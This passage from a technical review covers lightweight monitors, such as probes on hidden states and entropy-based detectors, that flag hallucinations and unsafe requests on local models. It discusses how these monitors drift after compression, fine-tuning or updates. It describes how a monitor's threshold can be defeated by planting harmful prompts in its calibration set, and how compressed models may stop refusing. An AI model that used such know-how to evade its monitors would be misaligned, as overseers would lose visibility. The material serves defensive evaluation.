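Chan and colleagues also found that the probe could predict from the first 20 sentences of reasoning whether the model's answer, up to 50 sentences later, would be safe. Every request in the experiment was harmful, so the probe learned to tell compliance from refusal and would need a separate check for whether a request is harmful. The smallest models, with seven billion parameters, would fit on many laptops and some phones if their weights were stored at 4 bits. At 20 tokens per sentence and 30 tokens per second, stopping 50 sentences early would save about half a minute of computation.

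## Experiments on flagging answers that are probably false

A monitor can often recognise harm from the words of an answer, but whether an answer is false depends on facts outside it. "The locksmith on Mill Road opens at eight" might be true today and false next month, yet the same model would compute the same hidden states for it both times.

Researchers call false or unsupported output hallucination. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) distinguish two kinds. In the first, an app gives the model a document to answer questions about, and any answer the document doesn't support counts as a hallucination. A monitor can use the document as evidence because it is in the model's input. In the second, there is no document, so the monitor has to rely on traces of what the model learned in training.

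Language models are often uncertain when they lack a fact, and many monitors rely on this. But *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents false answers that models gave with high certainty. Some of these errors occur because the model never learned the fact. *HACK* (2025) focuses on cases where the model has the correct knowledge but still gives a wrong answer with high certainty. A monitor that measures only uncertainty will miss both kinds of error.

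### Hesitation in numbers

Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is" and four tokens share all the probability for the next position. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is

$$H = -(0.97\ln 0.97 + 3\times 0.01\ln 0.01) \approx 0.17.$$

If they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is

$$H = -(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28.$$

With 100 tokens, the highest possible value is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

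The entropy is still 0.17 if the token with probability 0.97 is "Sydney", because the formula doesn't depend on which token has which probability. Entropy can also be high when a model splits its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra". A single entropy value is therefore weak evidence of whether an answer is true, and a detector has to find a pattern across the answer.

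### ShED-HD, a classifier for sequences of entropies

Vathul and colleagues designed their detector, ShED-HD, for edge devices. It converts each of the first 64 entropies into a vector and passes the vectors to a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time while updating a memory. One part reads forwards and another backwards, so the output at each position takes account of the entropies on both sides. An attention step then weights the positions, and a few small layers produce the final classification.

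The detector has 652,355 parameters and takes up 1.3 MB at 16 bits per parameter. Reading 64 entropies takes about 78 million operations, roughly 3% of what the 1.2-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimates needs for a single token, and the detector runs only once per answer. These figures are calculated from the architecture, because Vathul and colleagues report no latency or memory measurements and did not test the detector on an edge device. Part of the network reads the entropies backwards, so the detector has to wait until the answer ends or reaches 64 tokens.

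For training, Llama-3.2-1B answered about 2,300 to 2,600 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA, Jeopardy and BioASQ, which covers biomedicine. It wrote three one-sentence answers to each question. By GPT-4o's labels, its accuracy on the test questions was 42% for BioASQ and 33% to 34% for the other two.

The comparison included a linear probe trained on the same true-or-false labels. It also included semantic entropy, which has the model answer a question ten times, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. A semantic entropy probe estimates this entropy from one hidden state. The table gives macro F1. "Familiar" means the detector was trained on questions from the same collection, and "new" means it was not. Semantic entropy has no trained head, so its scores are the same for both.

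| Detector | BioASQ, familiar / new | TriviaQA, familiar / new | Jeopardy, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShED-HD | 69.6% / 65.1% | 69.4% / 66.8% | 68.1% / 67.9% |
| Linear probe | 67.7% / 54.2% | 70.3% / 65.5% | 69.8% / 64.6% |
| Semantic entropy probe | 60.5% / 51.9% | 64.5% / 62.2% | 65.6% / 58.6% |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 60.7% | 73.2% | 68.4% |

Random guessing would score about 49%, so even the best results are moderate. ShED-HD and the linear probe perform about equally on familiar questions, but ShED-HD leads by one to eleven points on new ones, with the largest lead in biomedicine. A plausible reason is that the model's uncertainty may look much the same in any subject, while a hidden state also reflects the topic.

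The probe was a fairly weak baseline, though, because it read one token at the last layer, and middle layers have often done better in other experiments. Vathul and colleagues also used only one local model and gave no margins of error. Their results support trying entropy on a phone, particularly when the runtime doesn't give access to the layers, but they don't show that entropy generally works better than hidden states.

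A developer may not need a trained network to flag answers that are probably false. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) describe the Calibrated Entropy Score in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. The score combines the mean and maximum entropy of an answer by comparing them with a reference distribution. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, they found no statistically significant difference between its performance and that of methods that sample several answers.

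*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) computes entropies inside the model as well. At every layer it takes three vectors (the output of the attention step, the output of the feed-forward step and the hidden state) and applies the model's own final step to each, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It keeps only the entropies of these distributions. For a 16-layer model with a hidden size of 2,048 and 128,000 possible tokens, applying the final step 48 extra times takes about 25 billion operations, ten times the work of producing the token. A phone could do this for one token per answer but hardly for all of them.

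### Hidden states against output probabilities

A much broader comparison comes from Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, who ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The smallest of their models was Llama-3.2-3B. Their simplest detector, perplexity, uses only the probabilities of the $T$ tokens that the model wrote:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big).$$

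SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's network, which reads a language model's hidden states. MIND also reads hidden states and was designed for live use. SelfCheckGPT samples further answers and checks whether they contradict the first. The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.2-3B.

| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | News summaries | Tool calls | Average of 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
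| SelfCheckGPT, five samples | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| SAPLMA | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| MIND | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Perplexity does as well as SAPLMA on trivia but is barely better than guessing on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Both hidden-state detectors reach 0.75 on TruthfulQA. A model may well assign high probability to a popular myth, so this is some evidence that hidden states can reveal confident errors. The evidence is limited because the test had only 154 answers and the detectors were trained on other TruthfulQA questions.

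Access to hidden states doesn't guarantee a good detector. The eight methods that use them averaged 0.659 on this model, slightly below the 0.665 average of the five that use probabilities. Some of the eight did barely better than guessing. None of the detectors in the table does well on every task, and on news summaries the two hidden-state detectors score far below SelfCheckGPT.

The lowest scores probably overstate how well those detectors work. Li and colleagues used the test labels to choose the direction of each detector's score, so a detector that ranked true answers as riskier than false ones would have its ranking reversed and still score above 0.5. An app maker has to choose the direction in advance.

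The trained detectors also had an advantage because Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training. A smaller run, made to measure resource use, suggests that the amount of training data matters. It used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, leaving about 60 for training. SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.72 on the same four datasets in the full evaluation. The AUROC for perplexity, which needs no training, did not fall. The smaller run's figures are rough because it had only about 20 test examples per dataset, but a developer with a few dozen labelled answers should probably start with perplexity.

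A detector can lose more accuracy when the language changes than when the subject changes. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained small networks on how much the hidden states change between layers, together with attention and output probabilities. On Phi-4-mini, a compact multilingual model, a detector trained on English TruthfulQA reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the Arabic translation, as good as one trained in Arabic. On SILMA-9B, a model optimised for Arabic, the detector trained in Arabic scored 0.79, while the one trained in English scored 0.43, worse than guessing. An app maker therefore needs labelled answers in every language the app supports, at least for testing.

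### Training the head and the model together

The detectors described so far leave the local model unchanged, but Ridder and colleagues trained the detector and the model together, for apps that search a set of documents and put the best passages in the prompt. Their training data come from Wikipedia statements with references dated after 23 May 2024, too recent for the models that answered the questions to have learned. Half the prompts include a passage that contains the answer. The rest include only passages on similar subjects that don't contain it, so the model should decline to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cloud model, marked the unsupported tokens in 18,492 answers. One person checked 100 of these answers and agreed closely with Gemini's labels, with an F1 of 95.4%.

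The head is a three-layer network with 3.7 million parameters, or 7.4 MB at 16 bits each. It reads the middle layer and scores each token as the model writes it. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}, \qquad \lambda = 1,$$

where the first term penalises poor predictions of the next token and the second penalises wrong verdicts from the head. The model itself changes through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Errors in the head's verdicts adjust the matrices in the layers below it, which pushes the hidden states of supported and unsupported tokens apart.

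This changed the models' output, and on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 it also raised the AUROC for separating the two kinds of token at the middle layer from 0.789 to 0.896.

| Share of answers | Llama 2 7B, before / after | Qwen3-4B, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, all prompts | 57.0% / 13.3% | 5.6% / 3.6% |
| Hallucinated, passage contains the answer | 43.0% / 15.5% | 8.3% / 5.5% |
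| Hallucinated, passage lacks the answer | 70.9% / 11.1% | 2.9% / 1.7% |
| Refused | 23.0% / 45.2% | 45.2% / 46.8% |

Llama 2 improved largely by learning to decline when the passages didn't contain the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers helped much less. It cut the model's overall hallucination rate only to 43.8% and raised the rate for answerable questions to 60.9%. The head's training signal therefore seems to matter, at least for Llama 2. Ridder and colleagues did not run this control on Qwen3-4B, the more plausible model for a phone. Qwen3-4B made few such errors to begin with and improved by only two points.

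An app maker who adopts this method ships a modified language model. The model's answers remained fluent and relevant in these tests, but Ridder and colleagues did not check whether it had become worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic or translation. Preserving the model's ability to write reduced the head's accuracy only slightly. On Qwen3-4B, training for detection alone and moving the head to the last layer raised the token-level AUROC from 0.927 to 0.937.

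The monitor scores a whole answer by its highest token score. Its AUROC was 0.949 on the test portion of its own dataset and between 0.727 and 0.904 on three other datasets. In these tests, Qwen3-4B read answers written by other models, as a separate guard does. It is less certain how well the monitor catches the rarer errors in Qwen3-4B's own answers.

The size of the local model matters more here than it did for unsafe requests. With the same method, token-level AUROC was 0.783 for a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, 0.861 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.885 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.927 for Qwen3-4B.

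The head also performs much worse without a document. On questions about popular Wikipedia subjects, its AUROC for whole answers was 0.961 when the document agreed with what the model had learned, 0.938 when the document contradicted it, and 0.693 when there was no document. Comparing an answer with a document is evidently easier than judging whether the model's memory is right.

### Sampling several answers on a small model

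Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT don't require training a head, but they need extra answers. Li and colleagues measured about 224 tokens per question for five extra answers. At 10 milliseconds per token, the phone assumed earlier would take 2.2 seconds to generate them one after another. If the runtime could generate all five in parallel, it would fetch the model's weights once for each group of five tokens and finish in about half a second, with the same amount of arithmetic. Both the time and the arithmetic would increase in proportion to the length of the answers.

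After generating several answers, most sampling methods need a second model to compare their meanings. For semantic entropy, five answers make ten pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes up to 20 runs of the second model. Li and colleagues measured about 440 seconds per 100 examples for most sampling methods on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 4.5 seconds for perplexity.

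Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested whether this extra computation is worthwhile on models small enough to fit on a phone. They stored Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B at 4 bits and asked each 200 TriviaQA questions. Token margin uses only the output probabilities of the first answer. The lexical method measures how many words that answer shares with five sampled ones. The table gives AUROC with 95% confidence intervals.

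| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Lexical overlap | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

Semantic entropy ranked last of the four detectors on Llama and first on Qwen. Five of the six pairs of detectors changed order between the models, giving a rank correlation of −0.80. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts". With only four detectors, however, unrelated rankings would have a correlation this low or lower one time in six. The intervals also overlap heavily, and the best and worst detectors on Qwen differ by less than 0.04. It is safer to conclude that a developer can't assume the best detector on one small model will be the best on another.

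The labels are a bigger problem. The audit counted only 12 of Llama's 200 answers and 5 of Qwen's 200 as correct, so each AUROC depends on how the detector ranked those few answers. Accuracies of 6% and 2.5% are hard to believe, since Vathul and colleagues' much smaller Llama model got a third of its TriviaQA questions right. Quantization is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Vathul and colleagues' grader, GPT-4o, accepted any answer that contained the right fact, whereas Mittal and Mittal required an exact match or sufficient word overlap. Their method probably marked many correct answers as false because they were full sentences, so the detectors may partly have been ranking answers by their form.

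Mittal and Mittal found a similar fault in labels for TruthfulQA. A standard word-overlap method marked about 60% of the small models' answers as correct, at least twice the accuracy others have reported for models of this size. With these labels, all four detectors scored close to 0.5.

They say the lexical method takes little compute, but it needs the same five extra answers and only avoids running the second model. Token margin is the only detector in the audit that adds almost no work, and its confidence intervals overlap those of the sampling methods on both models. The audit therefore gives a phone developer little reason to use sampling. It didn't include any hidden-state probes, so it can't show how a monitor head would compare, and because it ran on a server graphics card, it can't show how long any of the detectors would take on a phone.

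### Acting on the score

Small models answering trivia, at least, give false answers far more often than users make dangerous requests, so flags for false answers are more likely to be correct. Suppose a model gives 900 answers, of which 600 are false, and a monitor has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30%. The monitor flags 420 false answers and 90 true ones, so 82% of its flags are correct. If the scores for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.77, close to those of SAPLMA and MIND on Llama-3.2-3B.

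The head also leaves 390 answers unflagged, and 180 of those are false. A user who trusted every unflagged answer would be wrong almost half the time. With a model that errs on only 5% of questions, about 2% of the unflagged answers would be false, but only 11% of the flags would be correct. The same head may therefore need a different threshold, or a different response to a flag, when the questions become easier.

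A high risk score can justify declining to answer, showing a warning or looking for a source. Declining makes sense if a wrong answer could hurt someone and the user can ask elsewhere. People may learn to ignore a warning that appears on half of all answers. Li and colleagues caution against treating benchmark scores as guarantees in high-stakes uses, which they say need human review and testing on the task itself.

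Looking up a source can help both the model and the monitor, since Ridder and colleagues' head was much more accurate when it could compare the answer with a text. The app would need a connection or documents stored on the device. The head would then check whether the answer agrees with the source, so it would probably give a low risk score to an answer that accurately repeats an outdated page.

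## Tests of a frozen head after the model is compressed, fine-tuned or updated

A head that reads hidden states is trained on one version of a model. A frozen head keeps the same weights and threshold when the model changes, which happens often on phones and laptops. A developer may train the head on the 16-bit model and then ship a 4-bit copy. The app may load a LoRA adapter for its own task, and the model's maker may release a new version a few months later. Phones install updates at different times, so several versions can be in use at once.

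After the model changes, its hidden state usually has as many numbers as before, so the head still returns a score and the app still compares it with the threshold, with no visible error. The developer has to test the head to find out whether the score still means the same thing.

### Ranking after quantization and fine-tuning

Duan trained the four monitors described earlier on two unmodified models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the monitors and tested them on changed versions of the same models. Qwen had twelve changed versions: five used different forms of quantization, three used LoRA adapters, three had the same adapters merged into the weights, and one used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model. Gemma had nine, because three of the quantized versions did not exist for it. Each combination of model, monitor, change, layer and training sample counts as one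 cell, for a total of 2,520.

| Change to the model | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, bitsandbytes (8-bit and 4-bit) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
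| LoRA on a quantized model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is designed to reproduce the original model's output, and Duan suggests that this also keeps the hidden states close to their original values. Fine-tuning is not designed to preserve the output. Merging the adapter into the model's weights made almost no difference, so the harm comes from the weight change itself, not from how the software applies it.

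The 2,520 cells come from only 21 changed models, each reused across six layers and five training samples. Those models represent only eight different fine-tuning runs if each merged adapter is counted with its original. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning appears on both models and is too large to be an accident, but the 43% figure is a much weaker guide to how the next adapter will behave.

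The monitor for personal information was the most fragile. Its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful intent, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests that resemble safe ones. These percentages include the quantized models, where only 16 of 840 cells had a fall that large. Even if all 16 belonged to the personal-information monitor, at least 82% of its fine-tuning cells had one too. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have altered the features the monitor uses.

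For harmful intent, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points, even with the threshold reset for the changed model.

Heads that read the answer may degrade more than heads that read the prompt. In a smaller check of 12 cells, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for answers and 0.030 for prompts.

### Whether the tested formats match those on phones

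The compression methods Duan tested only partly match those used on phones. bitsandbytes is mainly for graphics cards, though its 4-bit format stores weights at about the precision a phone would use. AWQ was intended for compressing models to run on devices. W8A8 stores both weights and intermediate values in 8 bits, as some phone accelerators do. Duan did not test GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, or any phone runtime. The study used GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 only on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the model that would fit most easily on a phone was tested only with bitsandbytes.

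Five different methods gave nearly the same result, so other formats with 4 bits or more will probably behave similarly. The experiments don't justify the same prediction for 2-bit or 3-bit models, where the rounding is much coarser.

A developer who ships only one format can mostly avoid the question of whether a frozen head still works after quantization by running the training prompts through the quantized model in the phone's own runtime and training the head on those hidden states. This takes no more labels than training on the 16-bit model. Retraining for each format becomes tedious when the app supports many, and a frozen head with a spot check on each format is then a reasonable compromise.

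### Realignment without labels

Fine-tuning seldom destroys the information a head uses. When Duan trained new probes on the changed models, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the frozen ones had lost. The useful direction in the hidden states had moved, but the frozen weights still pointed along the old one.

Realignment moves the new hidden states back. A developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and saves both sets of hidden states, $h_i$ and $h'_i$. One common way to match them is to find the matrix $A$ that minimises

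$$\sum_i \lVert A h'_i - h_i \rVert^2.$$

The frozen head then reads $Ah'$ instead of $h'$. Every monitor that reads that layer can use the same matrix. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimates, $A$ has about 4.2 million numbers and would take up 8.4 MB, but the device does not need to store it for a linear probe. Because $w\cdot(Ah') = (A^{\top}w)\cdot h'$, the developer can compute the new weights $A^{\top}w$ once and ship a head of the original size.

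Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. The head needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. The personal-information monitor's AUROC was originally 0.855. It fell by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Realignment matrices fitted to shuffled pairs of prompts made the heads much worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

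Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. Neither condition involves a threshold.

### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how a fixed threshold performs after the model changes. They trained linear probes on the average hidden state of each prompt, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and replaced the model with a later public version. Their 18 main test conditions cover 16 updates to models of up to nine billion parameters.

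The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so the head would have flagged about one harmless request in seven. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any cell, and every head still met Duan's two criteria.

An example with two bell curves shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the harmful average is 3 standard deviations higher. A threshold that flags the top 1% of harmless prompts sits 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. The head then catches 75% of harmful prompts, and its AUROC is 0.98.

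If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new average for harmless prompts, and 9.2% of them exceed it. Recall rises to 95%. AUROC is still 0.98 because the order of the scores has not changed. If the update instead lowers every score by the same amount, the false positive rate falls to 0.04%, but recall drops to 37%.

Something close to each case occurred in practice. The table shows six of the updates. Each ratio is an average over many random choices of calibration prompts, so the largest is slightly above 15.12 divided by 1.01.

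| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
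| Qwen2 7B chat to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

An app maker is unlikely to ship a base model and then replace it with a chat version, so the four updates from one chat release to the next are the most relevant. Two of them barely changed the false-positive rate, one doubled it, and one, the second Mistral update, lowered both the false-positive rate and recall. The drop in recall is more dangerous than the extra false alarms, because users complain about false alarms, but missed detections are likely to go unnoticed.

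Whether an update raises or lowers the false-positive rate also depends on which prompt positions the head uses. When Shire and Kim used only the last position instead of the average across positions, the Llama and Qwen updates both cut the false-positive rate by at least half. They chose the layer again for that test, so the layer may account for part of the difference. Those two updates also changed the default text that the chat format adds to each prompt, which is part of the head's input.

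The overall false-positive rate can stay the same while the rate for one kind of prompt changes. After the Phi update, the head flagged 2.2 times as many of XSTest's harmless questions with alarming words as before, although false positives on ordinary prompts rose by only 17%.

Shire and Kim tested the bell-curve explanation more generally. They took each head's scores for harmless prompts before the update, adjusted them to match the average and spread after the update, and calculated the resulting false-positive rate. The calculated rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 90% of 63 cells, a prediction they had recorded in advance. Among the 22 cells where the actual rate had clearly moved, it was that close in 77%. When they adjusted only the average, this fell to 41%, so spread matters too. In the worked example, a 20% wider spread with no shift in the average would raise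 a 1% rate to 2.6%.

A larger head did little to prevent the rise in false positives. Shire and Kim tried a small neural network on the same hidden states in nine cells, and its false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of them, compared with eight for the linear probe.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Duan found large drops in AUROC in nearly half of the LoRA tests, while Shire and Kim found none in their main test conditions. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Shire and Kim report results for the layer that worked best before the update, which is the one a developer would choose, and at other layers AUROC fell by up to 0.11. Duan pooled results from six fixed depths. Duan also trained probes on at most 700 prompts and used a single token, whereas Shire and Kim trained theirs on 3,200 and averaged over tokens.

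Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves. The median change in AUROC was −0.009, about a quarter of Duan's figure for LoRA, and they say they can't explain the difference. Their thresholds still failed after 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety preferences, when the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target. The same amount of training on Alpaca's everyday instructions raised the worst layer's rate to 1.6 times the target. More steps did not make the failure worse, so a developer can't assume that a very short fine-tune is harmless. Each adapter came from a single training run.

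### Resetting the threshold, and whose prompts to use

A drifted threshold is simple to repair and requires no labelling. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, runs them through the new model, and picks the score that 1% of them reach. In the nine cells where Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 stored prompts, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

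Recall at that rate then depends on the updated model. For the Mistral update with the 17-fold rise, recall was 35%, slightly below the 40% before the update. The reset brings false alarms back down but can't restore information that the head has lost.

Developers should still reset the threshold after realigning a head, because realignment does not reliably restore the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of realignment matrix, one fitted freely with a penalty on large values and one restricted to rotating or reflecting the hidden states. The false-positive rate stayed more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in all 27 cases with the first kind and in 13 of 27 with the second.

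The stored prompts must be harmless, because even a few harmful ones can ruin the threshold. If the threshold is set so that 1% of 1,000 stored prompts may reach it, someone can use up that 1% by slipping in ten harmful prompts with very high scores. The new threshold then ends up above the score of every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests of this attack, the head caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts.

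This could happen without a break-in if an app maker adds prompts that users report as false alarms to the harmless set, because an attacker could report harmful prompts as false alarms. Using recent traffic instead of stored prompts carries a similar risk. Shire and Kim simulated a method that keeps the share of flagged traffic constant across an update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% at the same time, recall fell to between 21% and 32%.

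### The same weights on different hardware

An unchanged model can produce different hidden states on different chips or software, because they add numbers in different orders and round after each addition. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding 0.004 to 0.004 first and then adding the sum to 1.00 gives 1.01.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested whether a probe's verdicts change when the model runs with a different number format or batch size (how many texts it processes together). The experiments used three formats, three batch sizes and three models with four to eight billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 probes under one setting and ran them under the others. When the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about 1 in 1,300.

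During decoding, the share of verdicts that changed rose to 2.8% by the twentieth token, and nearly all of the increase came from changes in the generated text. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and from then on the model writes a different answer. Where the recorded tokens matched, 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where they differed. Verdicts changed in both directions about equally often, and AUROC was almost unchanged.

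The probes classified film reviews and spam messages rather than unsafe requests, and all the tests ran on server graphics cards with unquantized weights. Batch size hardly matters on a phone, which serves one user, but an app may run on dozens of different chips. Shire and Kim got similar results on two generations of Nvidia cards. The hidden states were identical at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate showed a relative change of at most 0.3%.

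The only complete failure was Gemma-3-4B in float16, a common 16-bit format. The model produced values above 65,504, the largest number the format can hold, and every hidden state at three of the four recorded layers became "not a number". Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, such a value never counts as at or above a threshold, so a head that flags scores this way would never flag anything. The model's own output also failed, which a developer would notice, but a monitor should still treat an invalid score as an error and not as a pass.

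Simulated noise can produce more alarming results. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues disturbed a safety classifier's input by what they describe as about one degree, and its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. A turn of one degree changes a vector by about 1.7% of its length. Khatri measured rounding differences of roughly 1% that changed hardly any verdicts, so the size of a disturbance alone does not predict the damage, and tests on real updates are a better guide. Sahoo and colleagues' more useful finding is that the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, so a developer can't rely on falling confidence as a warning.

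### A working head on a model that has stopped refusing

*Frozen input-harm probes under compression*, an anonymous study described by Shire and Kim, warns that a frozen head can keep its AUROC on a compressed model that may no longer refuse harmful requests. A stable AUROC therefore does not show that compression has left the model's safety training intact. The study also found that the head flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after 2:4 pruning, which sets two of every four weights to zero. Subtracting the compressed model's average hidden state from the head's input restored most of the lost recall.

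*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that models compressed by 50% still have a direction in their hidden states that controls refusal. Removing that direction made attacks succeed more often, and adding it to harmless requests made the models refuse them. The experiments located the direction separately in each compressed model, so they show that the mechanism survives compression, but not that a compressed model refuses as reliably as the original.

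Recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate abilities, as Llorente-Saguer's results with heads on models altered to stop refusing also suggested. A head is most useful when a compressed model recognises a harmful request but answers it anyway. The developer has to test refusals separately by reading the model's responses.

### Carrying a head to a different model

Realignment needs a new model with hidden states of the same kind as the old one's, or at least a matrix fitted to each pair of models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting anything to the new model. They work at Qualcomm, which makes phone chips. Their method describes a prompt by its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Let $g(x)$ be the hidden states of all layers joined end to end. For anchor $a_i$,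 the head's input is the angle

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}.$$

With 600 anchors, the head always takes 600 numbers as input, whatever the size of the model. Moving the head to a new model only requires running that model once on the unlabelled anchors. The method works if the same texts are similar to each other in different models, even though each model represents them with different numbers.

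The results are promising for ranking. On average, a transferred head kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance that it would have had on its own model. For example, an AUROC of 0.90 is 0.40 above chance, so keeping 85% of that margin would leave an AUROC of 0.84. On unsafe answers to BeaverTails prompts, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864, and on ToxicChat from 0.875 to 0.836. These figures come from the better of two transfer methods, in which Bakker and Louizos picked the source model by testing its head on other labelled models. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of a similarly chosen head fell from 0.891 to 0.731.

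Anchors also seem to help when the same model's weights change. Shire and Kim report that Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 AUROC points on average after LoRA, and that anchored probes lost less. Those tests used XSTest, which was also the source of Duan's most stable monitor, so a monitor that is stable in one experiment may not be stable in another.

The drawback of anchors is their size. Storing 600 anchors for all 16 layers of the illustrative 1.2-billion-parameter model takes 39 MB at 16 bits. Because Bakker and Louizos compute the angles for every token of an answer, the assumed phone would spend 0.66 milliseconds per token fetching the anchors, which adds almost 7% to decoding time. The head also needs access to all 16 layers. For one or two models, labelling new data and training a plain probe would probably give a smaller and more accurate head. Anchors make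 more sense for an app that must support many local models.

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) uses attention maps instead of hidden states. An attention map records how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Each layer of the language model has several attention heads, which are unrelated to monitor heads, and each produces its own map. Attention heads with the same function may be at different positions in different models. The researchers compared a hallucination signal at all 1,024 matching positions in Llama 2 and Mistral and found almost no correlation (0.04).

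*LEMON* is a network designed so that its output does not depend on the order of attention heads within a layer. It can safely ignore this order because reordering the heads does not change what a language model computes, provided the next set of weights is rearranged to match. The network also treats the layer's number as unimportant, which is only roughly true. After training on labelled answers from several models, it can monitor a new one without further labels. Across 16 models and six datasets, it beat the strongest competing method by up to 14 AUROC points and added less than 8% overhead to generation.

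Attention maps may be harder to supply on a phone than hidden states, because fast attention software usually discards attention values during the computation. The maps are also larger. In a model with 16 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, each new token in a 1,000-token conversation produces about half a million attention values. At 16 bits each, they take up about 1 MB, compared with 4 KB for one hidden state.

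### What to check after an update

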